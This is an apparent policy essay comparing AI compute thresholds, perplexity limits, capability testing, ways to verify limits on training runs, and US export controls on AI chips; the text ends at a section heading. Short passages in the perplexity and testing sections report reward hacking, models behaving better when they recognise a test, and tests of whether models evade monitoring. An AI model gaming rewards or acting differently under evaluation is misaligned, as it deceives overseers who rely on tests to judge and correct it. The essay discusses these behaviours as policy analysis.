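| 10²⁷ FLOP | 700 million | $1.4 billion |

Many start-ups could raise $14 million, and the price of training a model at this scale keeps falling as chips improve. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had already counted more than thirty models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP. A law that relied on this threshold alone would cover a growing number of companies that nobody would call frontier developers.

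Anthropic's June proposal did not rely on training compute alone. It also included revenue and spending conditions that would exempt most start-ups. Sacks's objection would be much weaker if Congress kept those conditions, though later lawmakers might remove them. He would be right about a bill that left them out.

Sacks and McCandlish want the compute threshold to serve different purposes, and no fixed number can serve both for long. Sacks wants it to identify the companies at the frontier, but budgets have grown so much that 10²⁵ is now too low. McCandlish wants it to identify capable models, for which 10²⁶ has become too high as efficiency has improved.

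### Alternatives to a fixed number

#### Lowering or indexing the line

Lawmakers could lower the threshold to 10²⁵ and make no further changes. At the rates in the erosion table, other than Scher's, this would restore roughly the coverage that 10²⁶ gave one or two years earlier, and coverage would then erode at the same speed. The new threshold would still miss DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴.

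Indexing would lower the line automatically each year. The law would need an estimate of *r*, and errors in it compound. If lawmakers assume that efficiency improves 3 times a year and it actually improves 6 times, the line will be 8 times too high after three years (2 × 2 × 2). An agency could correct the rate as evidence came in.

SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, would have had a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027, but only for models that cost more than $100 million to train (ETO, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). SB 53's drafters also considered letting officials adjust its scope by regulation, but the legislature replaced that power with a yearly report, starting in 2027, on whether to update the definitions (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Each change to the threshold will therefore take a new law,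 which is slow for a measure that can lose most of its usefulness in two years. The EU can adapt more easily because the Commission can amend its threshold without reopening the whole AI Act.

An indexed line gets harder to enforce as it falls. If it drops by a factor of 3 each year while computing becomes about a third cheaper, a training run at the line costs about a quarter of what it did the year before. Starting from $14 million, it would cost around $3.5 million after one year and less than $1 million after two. The line would still track roughly the same level of ability, but many companies and university groups could reach it. This problem comes from the technology, since a dangerous ability that becomes cheap really is within the reach of many people. A cost floor like SB 1047's would keep the number of regulated companies small by exempting most of those that could reach the line.

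#### Company size

Revenue and research spending are easy to audit and do not depend on algorithms. California added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 while the bill was before the Assembly and later raised it to $500 million. The FRONTIER Act would apply its full licensing scheme only above very large revenue and AI spending (thezvi, *AI #179 Part 2*).

A developer's size is a poor guide to what a particular model can do. A small company might train a dangerous model by distillation, and a state laboratory may have no revenue. Thresholds based on size would also cover a large company's harmless model along with its dangerous one. LawAI preferred compute thresholds to developer-based thresholds for these purposes, as long as lawmakers combined compute with other measures and could update the definitions quickly.

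#### Perplexity

Pachocki wants frontier developers to agree on limits in perplexity, together with other measurements, and not to pass each limit until they can monitor their models well enough, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Better pre-training methods improve perplexity immediately, so a perplexity limit, unlike a compute limit, does not weaken as researchers learn to train with less compute. An employee of METR, speaking for himself, called perplexity much better than compute alone for that reason.

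The main drawback, shown in Kaplan's table, is that a limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns that companies could manipulate the score, and that a limit on pre-training alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to score points dishonestly. He notes that Anthropic's recent models did better on automated tests for misaligned behaviour the larger their pre-training, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better, though models may behave better when they recognise a test.

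Scores are also hard to compare between companies because developers split text into tokens differently and use different test data. Regulators would have to run every model on the same secret text and use a common unit, such as the score per character. That seems feasible, but nobody has agreed on it.

#### Tested capability

Testing what a model can do is the most direct approach. Kaplan favors combining this with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, resident auditors, and a delay before a new model helps build its successor.

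Nobody can test a model before it exists, and a threshold that applied only after testing was complete would have come too late for the models that broke into Hugging Face, which were still under evaluation. Testing at intervals during training would help, but tests may become less reliable. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when developers are testing them, and current auditing methods to get worse as a result.

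This supports keeping compute in a smaller role. Developers know their approximate compute budget before a run begins, so a regulator can use a low compute threshold and a size condition to determine who must notify it and allow tests during training. It can then base any further requirements on the test results, and extend the rules to a smaller model with alarming results, as the Commission already can. This is close to what Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024. A missed model would escape some reporting for a while, but officials could correct the threshold afterwards.

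A cap on training has much less room for such corrections. MIRI's drafters think one model built above the cap could be fatal, so their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall as fast as methods improved. If methods improved threefold each year, the limit would need to be about 4 × 10²² after three years, which by their own figures sixteen H100 chips could reach in about a month. With sixfold improvement each year, it would need to be about 5 × 10²¹, which would take the same chips three or four days. Their inspectors would not look for a cluster that small. The treaty would probably slow improvement, because it would restrict research on algorithms and because researchers need large experiments to find many of the gains.

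## Can a limit on AI training be checked?

Supporters of a compute cap think inspectors can find the chips. People who compare AI with climate change doubt that finding them would do much to show whether a limit is being kept. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, "You cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor" because data, algorithms, compute and talent are spread across the world economy. Licensing depends less on such inspections, since an agency can demand a company's records and prosecute anyone who falsifies them, which one government cannot do to another.

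Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run above a set size before it starts, and to let the other side monitor it. Daley (2026) works through nearly the same case in *Proving the Negative*, published in War on the Rocks. The agreement would warn each government of what the other was doing without limiting what either could build, which makes it easier to agree on than a cap. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes one tougher version, a "verified slowdown" between the two countries.

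If the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, as in California's law, a training run of that size would take 29 days on 100,000 H100 chips at the speeds used earlier, and about 290 days on 10,000.

Inspectors would have to confirm that declared training runs match their declarations and that nobody is carrying out undeclared ones. Declared runs are fairly easy to check, because the developer can hand over records and wants inspectors to believe them. But a government can show that there were no undeclared runs only by accounting for all the chips that could have been used for one.

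### What an outsider could observe

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of chips. "Deployable now" means that working systems or prototypes exist. "Near-term" methods need engineering but no new science, and those that need research have no working prototype. These are the ratings that bear on the declaration agreement:

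| Method | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trade data on chip sales | Deployable now |
| Register of advanced chips | Near-term |
| Software that checks a chip's location | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI |
| Cloud companies' records | Deployable now |
| Software that recognises training | Deployable now if the provider cooperates, near-term if someone is trying to fool it |
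| On-site inspection | Deployable now |
| Chips that prove what they ran | Needs research |
| Meters built into chips | Needs research |
| Proof of how a model was trained | Needs research |

Ansari assigned the ratings from published work, without a panel of experts, and notes that secret projects may be further along.

#### Chip production and sales

Fewer than two dozen plants could make advanced processors in 2023, so officials could record each chip as it left the factory and track it to its owner. The register would show roughly how much training each country could do, but not how any chip was being used.

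A system for tracking AI chips would have gaps. If it accounted for 99% of 10 million chips, the missing 100,000 would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. Most of the shortfall would probably be due to broken machines and lost paperwork, but inspectors could not be sure. A chip in a shipping container gives off nothing that would reveal it, unlike uranium, which border guards can detect by its radiation. Chips have already got past American export controls, the nearest thing to a working system.

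Software could help locate chips. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so if the reply arrives within that time, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal travels both ways. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. However, it would only locate chips whose owners keep them in the system.

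#### Buildings and power

Satellites can photograph a large data centre under construction and detect its heat once it is running. The 100,000 chips in the example would draw about 130 megawatts before cooling, or 3.1 million kilowatt-hours a day. BLOOM, an open model trained in 2022 with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, nearly 900 times less. Power use is therefore a good way to identify the largest runs, but it is a poor sign of small ones.

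Power data cannot show what the machines are calculating, because a climate simulation or a busy chatbot service can draw as much electricity as a training run. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Still, Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by researchers who favor a pause, says that going well beyond current frontier models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Anyone training such a model in secret would have to convince the world throughout that period that the chips were serving customers.

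This advantage would shrink if developers could spread a large run over many smaller sites. They have already trained small models this way over ordinary internet connections, but nobody knows whether the method can scale as fast as frontier training runs are growing.

#### Logs

For billing, cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long, how they are connected and how much data passes between them. Software trained on such records has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in tests. Suppose inspectors applied it to 1,000 large jobs, 20 of which were undeclared training runs, and it misclassified 5% of the training runs and 5% of the other jobs. It would flag 19 of the 20 training runs and 49 of the other 980 jobs, and 68 cases is a manageable number to follow up.

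The tests, however, did not include attempts to disguise a job, which a government might make. The records also leave out chips that a company or an army runs in its own buildings, and no provider has a full record of a run split among several. The basic problem is that the country under suspicion keeps the logs. Even EU and American rules have relied on developers' own figures to apply their thresholds, and Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check those figures.

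#### Inspections

Inspectors need no new technology to enter a data centre, count chips, trace cables and question staff. They do have to be there at the right time. If they visit a site at random moments, the chance that at least one visit falls during a run is:

chance = 1 − e^(−length of run ÷ average gap between visits)

| Average gap between visits | 29-day run | 290-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 28% | 96% |
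| 30 days | 62% | over 99% |
| 10 days | 94% | over 99% |

Inspectors visiting a site would need logs or measurements from the chips, because racks of identical machines look the same whatever they are running. Frequent visits to every large site would also require many trained people. The most demanding audits, with surprise visits and destructive testing of sample hardware, are not yet practical.

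#### Hardware that attests to its own use

Better chips could do some of the inspectors' work. Nvidia's H100 has a sealed area that can sign a statement about the software it ran, using a key fixed in the chip at the factory. When Ansari wrote, this worked on only one chip at a time, while a frontier training run uses thousands together. The H100 also has counters that track its calculations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them.

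The developer could also save copies of the model at intervals during training and give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each. The inspectors would then pick a stretch of the run at random, repeat the calculation in a data centre that both governments trust, and check whether they get the same result. Repeating 1% of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁴ FLOP, or about three days on 10,000 chips. The method could expose a false account of a declared run. To rule out undeclared runs, inspectors would need similar records from every large group of chips.

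Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work had begun in April 2026, the system would be ready between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari guesses that chipmaking may stay concentrated enough to impose the features until about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones. A system ready in early 2034 would be too late on the pessimistic assumptions.

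Harack, Trager and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the University of Oxford. They judge that agreements regulating computing in data centres can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They reached this judgement while assuming that training can be spread over many sites with little loss, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and spy agencies will use AI, and that a treaty might have to cover even their secret uses. But they think detailed rules on AI weapons would still be hard to verify after five years.

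Their estimate is probably shorter than Ansari's because their scheme would install monitoring equipment in data centres, alongside a jointly checked centre for confidential calculations, so it would not have to wait for new chips to replace old ones. But the five years start only once governments make the effort. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described the people working on the technology in August as still a small group of engineers.

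### Why better checking can make agreement harder

Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, argues that better instruments alone will not produce an agreement, because information that proves compliance also reveals secrets. If China reported only how many chip-hours each data centre used each week, American analysts could work out when a laboratory began its big experiments, how often its machines failed, and how quickly the country could gather computing power in a crisis. They could also keep the figures and analyse them again years later with better AI.

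China would therefore want to report less. The United States would then be less sure that China was complying, and opponents of the agreement in Washington could use that doubt to demand more access. China would then fear spying even more and want to report even less. The same would happen with the roles reversed. Better analysis makes it easier to catch a hidden training run, but it also makes every piece of data more revealing, so the range of terms that both governments would accept could narrow.

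How hard a limit is to check depends on what else the site is used for. A missile silo is easy to see from above and has only one use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for weapons, and the factory around it may hold trade secrets, which is part of why the Biological Weapons Convention has no permanent inspectors. Data centres fall in between. They are large and visible, but the same chips might serve commercial customers and an intelligence agency on the same day.

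Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is for monitoring equipment to report whether the country is complying and as little else as possible, and for the country to be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have limited leaks of other information in six small test tasks. Daley says it is still conjecture that this could work for frontier computing against a hostile government.

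Daley also doubts that engineers can say when checking is good enough. He sees that as a political choice, as it was with the 1963 inspection quota. Opponents of a full test ban could always cite bombs muffled in underground cavities, and opponents of an AI agreement could cite each new way to hide a training run. Daley suggests that American and Chinese experts test the methods together before their governments take fixed positions. Scientists from many countries did this for the full test ban, though it took them two decades.

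#### The low-tech reply

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* gives the best reply, which is that tools that protect secrets and also withstand a hostile state would be welcome, but a slowdown does not have to wait for them. Governments that wanted one enough could put people in the laboratories and data centres to watch closely. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, supports a halt and similarly says that existing chips can be monitored as long as inspectors have physical access. Remote checks might be enough only for newly designed chips.

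This is a good answer to the claim that checking is impossible, but it does not remove Daley's problem. Inspectors with full access to a laboratory would see nearly everything he expects governments to protect. American companies already accuse Chinese ones of copying their models and would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors. The reply is, in effect, that governments should accept this exposure, and whether they will depends on how much they fear the alternative.

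Governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent thirteen years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, checking what came out. They did not need to see how workers built the missiles. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) uses the same treaty as an example of very intrusive checking, and says that the main obstacles to verifying nuclear agreements have been political. That precedent is encouraging, but a missile leaving a factory is much easier to recognise than a training run.

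Countries could also reduce the conflict by keeping secret work on separate machines, so inspectors could see a great deal at the sites used for large training runs. Inspectors would still need some assurance about the secret sites, but governments would have less to argue over.

#### Checking the chip instead of the calculation

More than two dozen researchers proposed a different approach in October 2026. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips suited only to running approved ones. Inspectors could then examine chip designs and factories, and would have less need to know what a laboratory was calculating. *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, written for Nautilus by William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers, describes a pause of about ten years.

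The proposal goes well beyond declaring training runs, since it would halt new frontier models. It would still require checks on data centres at first, because the old chips could train models until their owners retired them. Both governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus.

### The trace a hidden run leaves

The CFC ban had an advantage that no AI agreement would have. Scientists found the unexpected CFC-11 by sampling the air, without asking for access to a single factory. Some hidden acts leave much better evidence than others:

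| Hidden act | What it leaves | What else could explain it | How long the evidence lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making CFC-11 | Gas in the air worldwide | Leaks from old foam and equipment | Decades |
| Nuclear test in the air | Radioactive debris, a flash | Almost nothing | Weeks or more for the debris |
| Nuclear test deep underground | A tremor | Earthquakes, though experts can usually tell them apart | Permanently, in recordings made abroad |
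| Large training run | Heat and demand for power | Any other heavy computing | Until the machines stop, unless somebody was recording |

CFC-11 also built up over time, so scientists who missed the extra gas one year could find it the next, and the ozone layer could withstand the delay. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP might take a month, and the resulting model is a file that its owner can copy. Daley therefore argues that governments need evidence while the run is still going, because afterwards they can no longer prevent it.

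The Economist reached a similar judgement in September 2026, in an article that also appeared as Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. It said that limits on training very powerful AI "might prove harder than monitoring stockpiles of nuclear weapons". It considered attaching a monitoring device to every training chip, which would take time to set up and give owners a new reason to hide their chips. According to ПРАЙМ's *Економист оценил возможность ограничения развития ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary, the article also cited the Future Society, a research organisation, as saying such monitoring would be possible only with investment and research.

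The comparison with nuclear stockpiles is partly right. Nobody can copy a warhead, and the material inside it is radioactive. But stored warheads are small and stationary, so treaties have mostly counted the missiles and bombers that carry them. A frontier data centre is much easier to find than a warhead in a bunker, but an agreement about training depends on knowing what the data centre is doing, which is harder.

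### How much doubt a treaty could tolerate

No treaty detects every violation. An agreement can still work if cheating is a bad bet. Let *p* be the chance of being caught in time, *G* what a country gains from a successful secret run, and *L* what it loses if caught, including sanctions and its rival's response. Cheating does not pay when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *G*, which means:

p > G ÷ (G + L)

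If the gain from cheating equals the loss from being caught, a 50% chance of detection is enough. If the gain is ten times the loss, the chance has to be above 91%, and if it is a hundred times the loss, above 99%. The same instruments could therefore be good enough for one agreement and useless for another. When Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, a secret training run might win a short lead, and rough monitoring of power and chips, backed by inspections, could deter it. If a government expects a permanent advantage, hardly any system would deter it. Daley adds that the leading country would then have little reason to join.

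Panda warns against planning only for the worst case. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, aims to notice in good time if a country diverts a significant quantity of material, not to account for every gram. Ansari wants a similar standard for chips, under which a state might manage to tamper with them but could expect inspectors to find the damage. That standard seems about right for an agreement to declare training runs. Even if one run in ten were missed, each government would know far more about the other than it does now.

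One missed violation in ten would be too many for MIRI's treaty. A government that shared its drafters' fear of extinction would have no reason to build a superintelligence in secret, because it would be destroyed too, so *G* is less than zero for that government. The treaty therefore needs near-perfect checking mainly against governments and companies that think the danger is exaggerated. Those governments are also the least likely to let inspectors into their laboratories.

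## Does control of the chip supply hold? The record of US export controls

American officials can refuse an export licence without anyone's consent, whereas inspectors need China's agreement to enter a Chinese data centre. The officials have refused licences for the most powerful AI chips since October 2022, so control of the chip supply is the only candidate lever with a long record. Supporters of a compute cap expect this control to hold because so few companies make the chips. People who compare AI with climate change expect buyers to evade it or build substitutes. Chinese companies have tried both but still depend heavily on American chips.

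### Four years of rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued the first rules on exporting advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them a year later, and sellers could no longer ship the chips to a third country "for an entity" based in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not expressly mention data centres in countries such as Malaysia that kept the chips and rented them to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips.

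In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required licences worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, and controlled the weights of some advanced models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. BIS did not formally remove it until November 2026.

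Meanwhile the administration relaxed the controls on China. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers its H200 chip, which calculates as fast as the H100. In January, BIS (2026) began reviewing licence applications for chips of that class case by case instead of refusing them almost automatically. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One reason was that China had in effect blocked H200 imports to push its companies towards domestic chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

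### The rule on rented chips

The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It applies as follows to a company selling AI chips to a data centre outside the United States:

1. The seller finds out whether the data centre rents computing power to companies that are based in China, or whose ultimate parent is. The rule also covers Macau and 21 other countries, including Russia and Iran.
2. If those customers together have access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", the seller needs a licence. Data centres that are networked to work as one count together.
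3. A data centre that won't answer questions about its customers counts against the seller, whom BIS then presumes to know of a violation unless the seller can clear up the doubt.
4. An operator that starts serving such customers after it has the chips needs a licence itself.
5. Operators that were already serving them had 90 days to get one. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027.

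BIS rates each chip by its speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on:

processing performance = trillion FLOP per second × bits per number

For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, this is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800. Rounding that to 16,000 gives the size of the limit in chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100 chips

The unrounded figure is 758. Nvidia's newer B200 chip scores 36,000, so 334 of them exceed the limit.

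At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take 39 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, almost 13 months to perform 10²⁵, and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. A Chinese developer therefore can't train a frontier model on chips below the limit. The rule is also much easier to check than a training limit, because BIS only has to establish who has access to the chips, not what those users are computing.

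BIS will judge applications case by case. Separately, sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, because BIS sees a high risk that someone there will pass them on. Buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

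The rule has two gaps. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or videos for users. Some of the largest Chinese customers run such systems, and BIS would have to find out whether they were also using the chips to train models.

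The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording always covered data centres that rented more than half of their computing power to Chinese companies. Operators who relied on the old advice have good reason to object, and a successful court challenge could weaken the rule.

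### How much the controls have cost China

In November ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimated that China rented about a fifth of its AI computing power abroad. If the count includes only chips in clusters suitable for training the most advanced models, the share rises to a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100s. That is about as much computing power as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

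These figures are rough. In April the same newsletter had put the rented share at more than a third of China's computing power. It lowered the estimate after building a new model. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, puts the rented share at nearly a quarter and estimates that smuggled chips supply another fifth. If the institute is right, more than 40% of China's AI computing power came through routes the controls were supposed to close or had not yet reached.

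The controls have made it harder for Chinese companies to get computing power, but their models have stayed only about six months behind American ones. The companies made up part of the shortfall by relying on rented and smuggled chips, training on the outputs of stronger models, and using compute more efficiently. Nobody knows how close they would have been without the controls.

ChinaTalk also modelled how much the remote-access rule will delay Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of computing power in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. The largest source of uncertainty in the model is how much of the rented computing the rule will stop. Each additional 10 percentage points stopped adds slightly more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. If the effect is proportional, stopping half of the rented computing would delay China by at least five months, and stopping all of it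 by at least ten.

ChinaTalk points out that the gain in capability would probably be smaller, because developers who are behind can copy methods and learn from stronger models. But they also need chips to serve large numbers of customers, and the limit is low enough to affect that too.

The first reports are consistent with a moderate effect. Moonshot rents computing power to train its models and prefers overseas providers. If it loses all overseas access, it expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is also late, but that delay began before the rule could have had much effect, and one source attributed it partly to American companies' better defences against distillation. Another year of releases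 would be much better evidence than these anonymous forecasts.

Moonshot is also trying to rent more chips in Europe, and a consultant quoted in Hindustan Times thinks middlemen might be able to lease chips for Chinese developers in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The rule applies worldwide, so leases above its limit would be violations if the operators knew who the customers were. But each new country gives BIS another set of companies to investigate.

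### Megaspeed and the will to enforce

The case of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, shows how slow enforcement can be. Megaspeed has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. American investigators began investigating it for possible export violations in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sale list, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS took another 17 months to add Megaspeed to the Entity List, the official US trade blacklist.

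BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November 2026, only after a scandal. On 29 October the New York Times had reported that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. China calls the accusation groundless. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair and resigned on 12 November, then returned on 23 November after President Trump lobbied the board.

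Megaspeed's addition to the US Entity List is weaker evidence of smuggling than the headlines suggested. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert chips, but did not say they had. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the criminal investigation continues.

The Megaspeed affair is better evidence about enforcement. According to the Times, Commerce agents investigated the company for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Officials had left other companies alone too. BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, and Reuters had reported in June that the government was holding off on listing more than 100 companies it considered security risks, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. HeadTopics'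 *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe* repeats both points.

In the CFC-11 case, scientists could publish what they found in the air whether or not governments liked it. Megaspeed's supplier, the investigators and the intelligence agencies held the evidence about the company, and the public learned of it through leaks. A government that prefers not to look for violations of its own export controls can therefore avoid finding them for a long time.

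The remote-access rule could have the same problem. In its announcement, BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, unusual wording for an agency to use about its own rule. This suggests that the officials who have to enforce the rule were not the ones who wanted it. But pressure on them is growing. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have promised investigations, and Nvidia says it has begun using technology that tracks where its chips are.

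### The substitute China is building

A more lasting threat to the controls is that China may learn to make enough good chips of its own. Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier. The bank UBS estimates domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025.

That forecast may be less dramatic than it sounds, because a share can rise without any increase in production. Suppose Chinese companies supply 40 of every 100 AI processors sold in China, and foreign companies supply 60. If the controls cut the foreign supply to 5 and the Chinese companies make no more than before, their share rises to 40 ÷ 45, or 89%, even though China gets fewer than half as many chips.

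The number and quality of China's chips matter more, and both are still limited. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, cannot make the most advanced chips and is expanding slowly. CXMT, a memory maker, has started producing a type of memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Much of the difficulty comes from China's limited access to advanced chipmaking machines, which the United States has also restricted since 2022. Controls on the machines may therefore hold up better than controls on the chips.

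The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to design chips and have foreign foundries make them. TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to Chinese customers while they work out what the rule allows, according to press reports cited by ChinaTalk.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how the computing power installed in the United States could compare with the total available to Chinese companies under two scenarios. In one, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the other, the US government enforces the controls strictly and withdraws the H200 licences.

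| American policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement gives a larger advantage in every column, but the policy may affect which column applies. Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls would speed up China's drive for self-reliance. If strict enforcement made Chinese chipmaking grow quickly, and managed access would have kept it slow, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and the United States would have gained from strict enforcement only in the years before then.

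The H200 episode is evidence against the strong version of that argument. When Washington offered China a fairly good chip, Beijing refused it to protect its own industry, so it seems set on self-reliance whether or not the US will sell. Chinese companies were much keener to get the chips than their government was. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in data centres in Southeast Asia, though BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Tighter controls probably push these companies towards domestic chips. Tencent plans to buy more of them next year, Alibaba expects to train its models increasingly on its own hardware, and DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's processors.

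Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether those systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks the change could later leave Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

The CFC ban was easier to keep because the substitutes did less harm to the ozone layer. Chinese chips that replace Nvidia chips can train the same models, so US export controls weaken as those chips improve.

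### Protecting a lead or setting a common limit

The Montreal Protocol's trade measures cut off non-members until they joined or followed its rules, and members also had to reduce their own use. American chip controls depend on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer that accepted every safety rule in this debate would still need a licence, which BIS might refuse. An American developer could reject all those rules and still buy as many chips as it could afford. The controls reduce the number of chips in China but do not limit how many the United States uses.

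Some parts of the controls press other countries to cooperate. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). In the San Francisco Declaration, the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries promised to protect AI technology and its supply chains, The National reports. The Diffusion Rule went a little further by giving easier access to places that accepted security conditions (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). In each case, governments would help keep the technology from others without having to limit their own AI.

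Anthropic and others who favor tight controls make an argument that suggests the controls could turn into a common limit on both countries. According to Rhodium Group, they think the United States can safely slow its own developers only if China slows down in parallel. Controls would slow China without an agreement, and a secure lead might make Congress more willing to slow American developers. The controls also produce some of what a treaty would need, such as records of who owns the chips, where they are and who rents them.

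US export controls could also give China a reason to accept a limit on the size of training runs. BIS has not published criteria for its case-by-case reviews, so it could license a data centre to serve Moonshot on condition that no training run exceeded an agreed size. Renting chips suits this better than selling them because the operator keeps the usage records and can cut off a customer who breaks the terms. In Rhodium Group's managed-access scenario, Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers, which would hold those records.

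The case against such an offer is that China has little reason to trust it. China would have to limit its best models in exchange for access that the United States could withdraw at any time. Its response to the H200 has already shown that access alone does not tempt it much. An American government that believed the controls were working would also be reluctant to trade away its lead. The offer is worth less every year that Chinese chipmaking improves. Rhodium Group estimates that the American advantage under strict enforcement would be 12 times in 2027 but might be only 5 times by 2030.

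The objections seem stronger, at least while the United States asks nothing of its own developers. A licence condition would have a much better chance if American companies had to observe the same limit on training, because China would then be accepting a rule that bound both countries. Congress may soon make even that harder. Lawmakers hope to attach the AI OVERWATCH Act to the yearly defence bill. Its latest version would stop Chinese customers, with no end date, from buying top-end chips or using them remotely, so a president could no longer offer either in return for a limit.

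## Was it narrowness or low cost that made the ozone treaty work?

One explanation for the ozone treaty's success is its narrow target, but several scholars think it mattered more that the phase-out cost the leading countries very little. Governments judged the phase-out partly by its cost, and Chinese officials would judge a limit on AI training the same way. If the narrow target produced the agreement, an equally narrow target for AI might make a similar agreement possible. If low cost produced it, a narrow target would mostly help governments that were already willing to stop.

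### What the United States stood to gain

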